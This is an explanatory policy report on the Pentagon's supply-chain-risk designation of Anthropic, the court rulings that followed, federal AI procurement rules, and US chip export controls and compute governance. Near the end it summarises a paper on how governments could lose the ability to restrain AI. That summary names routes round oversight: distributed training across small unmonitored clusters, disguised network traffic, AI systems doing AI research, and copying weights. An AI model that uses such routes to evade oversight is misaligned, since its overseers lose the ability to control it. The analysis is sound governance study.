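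Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a single term allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth required a lawful-use term in every AI contract the department signed.

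Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to lift the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would be a danger under the first and indispensable under the second.

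Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

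### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. It had already chosen Google's Gemini for GenAI.mil, followed by ChatGPT, and in January it added xAI's Grok. xAI had also reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its contract addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Its limit on weapons changes whenever the government changes its policy, whereas Anthropic had wanted a fixed limit.

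### One company, two designations

Hegseth relied on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
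| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Her order brought Anthropic little practical relief. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who later assessed Anthropic's draft bill, told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought the order did not cover the second designation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference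 in military purchasing during a war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin's final ruling examined the government's evidence, which was essentially a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum had relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found it undisputed that no such access existed. The government's remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did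 not meet the definition of a risk in Section 3252. The department had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic "we are very close here", which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

The appeals court was interpreting broader wording. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to do certain things counts as manipulating the product. He and Judge Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also accepted that the department could drop Claude entirely instead of reviewing it system by system, and that a hearing afterwards was sufficiently fair when the need was urgent.

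Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives examples of how broadly the majority's reading might apply. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" its product.

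The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive and the statute he applied did not require one. They are much harder to reconcile on why the department acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas found that it was reacting to a refused contract term and pointed out that it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Part of the difference may come from the actions each court was reviewing. Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, neither of which closely resembles a software purchasing decision.

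### Who decides what the military may do?

The department's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. If his company can forbid a lawful use, a private executive has limited national defence in a way that Congress never did, and he could choose a different limit next year. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, makes the operational argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage, because commanders have to know that a tool will work when they need it.

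This argument is stronger for AI than for most products. Cotra worried about a state whose AI serves its developer's values, and a government that lets a developer decide two questions today might depend on that developer to decide many more later.

Department spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth objected to Anthropic having a veto at all. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, has described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic rules out battlefield management and weapons development. He asked who supplies the department if not weapons developers,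 as Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The California court's record contains only the two narrower restrictions.

Amodei relied on Anthropic's knowledge of its own model when he told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, officials can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. A promise to follow the law therefore offers little protection against such surveillance. Anthropic also said that it had never objected to a particular military operation. It was declining to sell for two purposes, and the department was free to buy from another company.

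The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions, and Lin wrote that the department may buy from whichever AI supplier it likes. They disagree about whether the department, when it stops using Anthropic, may require other companies to stop too. The appeals court ruled that it may for work done on the department's behalf. The ban on all other business between Anthropic and contractors is the weakest part of the government's position, because the ruling it won does not extend that far.

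Seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, have objected that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. It looked to them as if he had decided first and sought reasons afterward. In their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warn that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. OpenAI's quick acceptance of the lawful-use term is at least consistent with this prediction.

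### The position at the start of December

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By late November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

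The exclusion remains in effect. The Pentagon reported in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, its main targeting and intelligence system. Other federal agencies may still buy them, because the appeals ruling covers only the department's own work and Lin found Trump's wider order unlawful.

### How agencies ordinarily buy AI

Most federal purchases of AI don't involve ultimatums or designations. The White House budget office sets the general rules in memoranda to agencies. Two memoranda from April 2025 cover how agencies use and buy AI, and one from December 2025 covers political neutrality in language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026, just after the Pentagon dispute became public. The European Union publishes voluntary model clauses for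 public bodies and updated them in 2025.

| Rules | Safety | Lock-in and portability | Number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum on using AI (M-25-21) | Testing before use, monitoring and human oversight where AI affects people's rights or safety | Encourages sharing and reuse of code and models | No requirement |
| Budget office memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22) | Continued testing; notice of major new AI features | Portable data and models, transfer of knowledge, clear pricing | Favours competition and American products; sets no minimum |
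| Budget office memorandum on neutrality (M-26-04) | Accuracy, and documents on how the model works | No requirement | No requirement |
| GSA's proposed clause | Prompt reporting of security incidents; limits on a supplier's right to refuse lawful uses | Government ownership of its data; no training on it without permission | American AI systems only |
| EU model clauses | Risk management, activity logs, human oversight and a right to audit | Documentation and rights over data | No requirement |

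The lock-in terms protect an agency's ability to change suppliers. Suppose an agency spends two years connecting a chatbot to its records and then wants to switch. Without a right to take out its data, prompts and settings in a usable form, it has to pay for much of that work again, so the old supplier can charge more. The terms do little, however, to create new suppliers.

The safety clauses cover whether a system works properly in the agency that bought it. For example, an office that processes benefit claims can demand tests on those claims. None of these rules covers how the developer trains its next model or what it does with unreleased ones. The two memoranda of April 2025 also exempt national security systems, so they would not have governed the military uses in dispute.

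GSA's draft would have applied much of the Pentagon's position to civilian purchasing. Under its terms, suppliers would license their systems for any lawful government purpose and would not let their own discretionary policies block the government's requests. The EU procurement clauses take roughly the opposite approach and mostly cover what the supplier must do to keep the system safe.

### What the money is worth

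Anthropic's case allows a rough estimate of how much pressure a government can exert through its purchases alone. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. A published figure for Anthropic's 2026 revenue is about $33 billion, but it probably does not cover the whole year, so the calculation below also uses $60 billion.

| | Amount a year | Share of $33 billion | Share of $60 billion |
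|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement at its maximum | $100 million | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Lost business with contractors and others (illustration) | $2 billion | 6% | 3% |

Anthropic says in its prospectus that government contracts make up less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. On revenue of $33 billion, that would be less than $330 million, which is consistent with the first row.

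These figures could be too high or too low. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the department cancelled before the two years were up. Public contract data would not show secret intelligence budgets. Some government use reaches Anthropic through companies such as Palantir and Amazon and may count as commercial revenue. Low revenue also doesn't mean low use, because GSA's August 2025 deal offered Claude to all three branches of government for a nominal $1. Developers evidently see value in having the government as a customer beyond the revenue it brings.

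Anthropic told the courts that exclusion could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate rather than an amount fixed by a court. A loss of $2 billion would be about twenty times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement. The government's influence as a buyer therefore comes mostly from its ability to turn other companies away from a supplier.

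Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the pressure and still grew quickly. The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. In November, Anthropic went public in a record-breaking share sale. A smaller developer, or one whose customers were mostly defence contractors, might have given in quickly.

### Several suppliers, one set of terms

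Government purchases are too small to keep several frontier developers in business, though this is a common argument for spreading purchases among them. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. OpenAI's share, at most $100 million a year if spread over two years, is about 0.2 per cent of the $50 billion it has committed to compute in 2026. All four companies were already at the frontier. A purchase of this size can help a small company that sells a specialised tool, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to pay for a frontier training run.

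Buying from several suppliers protects the buyer. The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, though the switch took months. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks collapsed. An agency with only one supplier would have had to accept that supplier's terms or do without its AI.

The same choice of suppliers weakened Anthropic's restrictions. Because rivals were ready to sign, Hegseth could treat the two limits as a defect in one company's offer. Competition got the department fewer conditions, much as it usually gets buyers a better price. If all four developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to negotiate. A market with more developers may not be safer, because the outcome here depended on what the largest buyer wanted.

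### Could a contract require someone who can say no?

A government with different aims could write safety into its contracts. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, but an agency could already require them as a condition of purchase. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat contracts as the second of three steps. A laboratory first publishes who can stop its systems, a contract then gives an outsider the power to stop them, and a law finally makes the arrangement lasting. They want a named person rather than a committee, a start date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of outsiders.

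Such a clause might require the developer to name one executive with authority to halt any frontier training run or internal use, and to show an evaluator once a year that the halt works. The evaluator could report to both the agency and the company. The contract would need to cover the developer's whole frontier programme, because a contract covering only the model on sale would not apply to the next one.

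Nothing obvious in procurement law rules out the clause, but the remedy is weak. If the executive ignored a warning, the agency could cancel the contract, but that would not stop the training run. On the figures above, a developer could refuse the clause and lose less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Threatening exclusion would put more pressure on the developer, but would stretch a law on supply-chain security even further than the appeals court did.

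That ruling creates a second difficulty. If a supplier's ability to cut off access can make it a supply-chain risk, a named executive who can switch off a deployed model might be one too. The clause would have to distinguish a halt to training, which leaves the customer's service running, from a halt to the service, which the Pentagon would presumably want to control. For a model already inside a weapons system, the department might reasonably insist that one of its own officers have the power to shut it down.

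An agency that depends on a model also has little reason to want its supplier's next training run stopped. In 2026 the Pentagon, the largest government customer, used its leverage to remove Anthropic's limits. Evaluators who reported to such a customer would need a way to take disagreements with it to Congress or the public.

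## Controlling chips: US export rules and their limits

A frontier developer can turn down a government contract and lose less than 1 per cent of its revenue, but it can't train a model without chips. Compute governance is the use of chips, data centres and cloud services to monitor or limit AI development. Unlike a product rule, it can apply before a model exists.

Sastry and colleagues set out the case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Research ideas, training data and finished models are all information, so people can copy them easily and send them abroad unnoticed. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, block shipments and try to find out where they went. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Nearly all the chips also depend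 on a few suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use compute to see who is developing what, steer resources towards particular projects, and enforce rules.

The supply chain is still extremely concentrated, and the US government has since relied heavily on chip controls. But it has aimed them at China and at countries that might pass chips on to China. The controls cover exports, so an American developer that trains in an American data centre doesn't need permission to use its chips.

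### How long a training run takes

A training run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips, each performing *s* useful operations a second, takes *C* / (*N* × *s* × 86,400) days. Chips never reach their full rated speed in practice. An Nvidia H100 working at about 40 per cent of its rating performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives these times for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws:

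| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 days (almost eight years) |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A firm with 1,000 chips effectively cannot complete the run, because its hardware would be obsolete before the run finished. A firm with 10,000 could complete it if it were willing to wait, so a rule that covered only clusters of 100,000 chips would miss some developers that could cross the threshold.

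Better chips shorten all these times. If a new chip is two and a half times as fast, 10,000 of them finish in 116 days. A limit on the number of chips therefore becomes looser with each generation, so regulators usually count in H100 equivalents. A limit in FLOP avoids this problem, but it covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, including some well behind the leaders.

More efficient algorithms cause the opposite problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need later, and how long 10,000 of today's chips would take to train it.

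| | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP, 289 days | 10²⁶ FLOP, 289 days |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 96 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5 days |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 32 days | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, 2 hours |

After a year, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss a model as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. It would also catch less efficient developers whose models were no more dangerous. A regulator can lower the threshold every year, but each time it has to watch many more companies. The gap between the two columns is also a reason to doubt confident claims about how long a particular threshold will last.

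### The Diffusion Rule: a quota for most of the world

The most ambitious American chip rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in its last days. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

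The rule divided countries into three tiers, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. Eighteen close allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. Most other countries had quotas.

According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company in a middle-tier country could receive about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year without a licence. Each country could receive 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. At the speed used above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four and a half years on 1,700 chips and 58 days on 50,000 chips in one place. So a middle-tier country could still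 have done a run of that size, but it might have had to use its whole three-year quota on one project.

Large cloud companies could exceed the quotas if they met strict security standards and gained trusted status. They still had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country. An American company with a million chips could have placed up to 250,000 across the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country, such as India.

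The rule also restricted exports of the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Companies could not send these weights to embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only firms headquartered in top-tier countries could store them, and only in secure data centres. Open-weight models were exempt because export licences cannot control a file that anyone can download, but this meant that a developer could avoid the restriction by publishing its model's weights.

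Seven Republican senators predicted that the rule would drive buyers to cheap Chinese chips. The Carnegie Endowment broadly supported the tiers but thought the 1,700-chip allowance was too generous, because a buyer could claim it several times through shell companies. It also thought the top tier should have been larger, since it left out Israel, Poland and Switzerland. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally removed the text only in November 2026. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations, unused, when Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic his letter in June.

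### A licence for every large buyer

In March 2026 reporters learned of a possible replacement. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from China's Fudan University that draws on reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios, describes a worldwide system based on the size of the purchase. A buyer of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light requirements. A buyer of a larger cluster would have needed the US government's approval before its supplier could apply for an export licence. Above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

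This plan would have limited companies rather than countries. It was the closest the United States has come to a licence for very large clusters, though it covered only clusters abroad. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, agreed that it could help keep chips from spreading but objected that it also covered allies, which suggested to him that officials wanted a bargaining tool more than a security measure. The investment condition supports his view, because money spent in the United States does not make a foreign data centre harder to rob or misuse.

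The administration withdrew the plan on 13 March without publishing it. Three days later the Commerce Department opened a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

### Selling the H200 to China

The administration had relaxed its rules for China while it was considering tighter ones for everyone else. Until January 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, refused licences by default for sales to China of advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200. Since then it has decided case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits.

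The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military users remain excluded. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip.

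These conditions limit the volume of sales and some uses. The volume limit is loose. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have sent 500,000 to China. With all of those chips, a single developer could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. The limit on use is hard to enforce, since a chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a military system. According to Fudan University, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that BIS would struggle to check what happened to the chips after they arrived.

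The trade eventually stopped for other reasons. Nvidia told investors in November that it was no longer selling licensed H200s, Bloomberg's Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

### Renting what you may not buy

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Its engineers could train a model remotely on chips in a Malaysian data centre. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that US rules already required a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries, wherever those companies were located. It was much less clear whether the rules covered rental.

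A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure rates a chip by its peak speed and the precision of its calculations. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

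At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer might try to cut this to about eight and a half months by renting just under the limit from each of fifteen data centres and combining them. To prevent this, the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share their workloads, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule would be harder to apply if the fifteen centres belonged to unrelated companies and only the customer knew that they were working on the same model.

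The control also covers chips already installed. A data centre in Brazil that bought its chips legally last year needs a licence if it starts renting enough of them to a Chinese developer. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Suppliers are supposed to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a centre's refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

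The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Eighteen months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that controls on one group of countries would push smugglers to the next, perhaps in Latin America. Brazil's addition suggests that officials now share that concern.

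BIS may not have the authority to control rental, which it had previously treated as a service outside the export regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on foreigners' remote use of chips, which has passed the House but not the Senate. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new power. The new rule tries to avoid this problem by attaching the licence to the chip and what its owner does with it. That gives the rule a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's order to Anthropic had, since a supplier does ship the chip abroad. The basis is weaker for chips that are already abroad and haven't moved.

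### The bills in the defence package

By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None was law yet, but they had gained support as senators questioned Nvidia about chips that may have reached China and about its dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling Blackwell-quality chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. It also has provisions against remote access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the version introduced in the House would give Congress 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department approved certain licences, and that Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution. This is a weak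 check on a president who wants the sale, because he could veto the resolution.

The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring a way to locate exported chips. The Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). US officials would negotiate with the allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. ASML, which makes such machines, expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. Late changes softened the Match Act to let ASML service its existing machines in China with American permission.

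The Match Act could have the most lasting effect of the three, because a country without lithography machines can't replace the chips it can't buy. But the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands might withdraw their cooperation if Washington pushed too hard, and that other countries would have more reason to support Chinese chipmaking if they couldn't rely on American supplies.

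| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; removed in November | Countries by tier, companies by allowance, and where companies may store model weights |
| Worldwide plan of March 2026 | Withdrawn before publication | Companies, by size of purchase |
| January rule on the H200 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped these sales | China, by volume, plus military uses |
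| November rule | In force | Use of data centres abroad by companies from embargoed countries; sales to five more countries |
| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Countries, and some remote use |
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Where exported chips may end up |
| Match Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Countries, through chipmaking machines |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Remote use by foreigners |

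### Tools that could reach developers at home

None of these measures would let an official stop OpenAI or Google from training a model in Texas. The same features of chips could also support domestic rules, and several such tools are partly in place or exist only in writing.

The mildest measure is a duty to report large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked the order. The remaining rules are piecemeal. The EU's notification duty covers only models meant for its market, and New York's disclosure statement will not cover individual runs.

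Cloud companies could check their customers, much as banks do. Under the November rule, data centres abroad are already expected to do this, but they check for Chinese ownership, not for dangerous projects. A domestic version would have cloud companies ask any customer renting, say, 10,000 chips who it is and whether it is training a frontier model. This would cover developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all their compute. Google and Meta own their data centres, so no outside company would check them.

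A chip registry would fill that gap by recording who owns each advanced chip and where it is, as governments do with cars. The United States has no such registry. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which would be a first step towards a registry.

Location verification is one way to check a registry's entries. A chip exchanges signed messages with a server whose position is known. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Frankfurt.

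The Chip Security Act would require something of this kind for exported chips within a year of becoming law. But the text that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits" instead. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal training, objects that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips first. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it with unannounced visits. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are.

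Two stronger tools remain proposals. A licensing rule would require a company to get permission before assembling or using a very large cluster, for example one of 100,000 chips. A cap would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap, partly because compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

| Tool | What exists | Does it reach an American developer at home? |
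|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | EU notification; New York's statement from January | In part |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Checks by data centres abroad on Chinese ownership | No |
| Chip registry | Malaysia's planned disclosures | No |
| Location verification | Nvidia's software for some customers abroad; the Chip Security Act is pending | No |
| Licence for very large clusters | Nothing in force; the March plan covered exports only | No |
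| Cap on training compute | Proposals only | It would |

The company in the earlier example, which trains a model in 2028 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and never releases it, would need 87 days on 100,000 chips. Even with disclosure laws, outsiders might not know about the model, but a registry would show that the company had the chips, and a reporting duty would cover the training run. If the company rented its chips, an official with legal authority could order the cloud provider to switch them off. Tools based on products or customers provide no comparable way to detect or stop the run.

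Officials could abuse the power to license clusters as easily as the power to halt training, so a licensing law would need the same protections, including published criteria and prompt court review. A registry would also need good security, since a list of every large cluster would interest foreign spies and saboteurs.

### How governments could lose the option

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, addresses the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day concluded that they had to.

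Barnett assumes that governments would cap training compute. They would gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the cap easier to evade, and let rival states verify the result. People could keep using existing models. The plan depends on training a model taking far more chips than running it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. Officials can therefore monitor the small number of huge clusters used for training, but not every small cluster that could run a model.

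The paper lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates each by how hard it would be to reverse. Three matter most for chips.

**Chips spread too widely.** Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. But smaller countries are buying more chips, legally and illegally, and smuggled chips leave few records. Governments might also stockpile chips in secret before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse. The risk depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, so a country could track 95 per cent of its chips and still miss enough for a large training run.

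**Developers learn to train across many small sites.** In distributed training, separate clusters work on one model and exchange their results over a network. If the technique becomes good enough, a developer could carry out a forbidden training run on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on distributed training. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for traffic between clusters, but a capable opponent might disguise that traffic.

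If AI begins to do AI research, the cap would no longer stop its progress, because a system that can improve algorithms needs only enough chips to run. Governments could also no longer slow research by tracking a small number of human experts. Deleting the system would not help much. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that no copy survives. Barnett rates creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

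The last of these is Cotra's feedback loop from the government's side. Barnett argues that the state's best tool stops working at about the time a company might outgrow it.

The paper offers no experiments, and its ratings are one researcher's judgment. Its estimate of algorithmic progress is also so broad that it is little help in predicting dates. A cluster of 100 H100s can perform about 10²³ operations in a month, a thousandth of 10²⁶. If efficiency triples every year, in a little over six years such a cluster could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model in a month. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the cluster could do this in about twenty months' time. Governments can build a regulator in six years, but they probably can't agree on a treaty and set up a worldwide inspection system in twenty months.

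Barnett argues that governments should act before they are sure, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Governments usually draw the opposite lesson from this uncertainty. He says they should find out where existing chips are and require new ones to carry location checks that users can't turn off. He also wants them to use export controls on chipmaking machines to keep production in a few places, pay for research on monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use, and make developers report their capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. The United States and China, he says, should begin sharing information as a basis for a later agreement. He does not ask governments to halt anything now.

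Most of these steps would be worth taking even if Barnett is wrong about the danger, because they would also help catch smugglers and enforce milder rules. The location checks carry more risk than he allows. Requiring chips to prove their location before they work might let Nvidia or the US government disable computers around the world. Foreign buyers would have good reason to look for another supplier, and if they found one, the supply chain would become less concentrated.

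### Do chip controls protect the biggest American firms?

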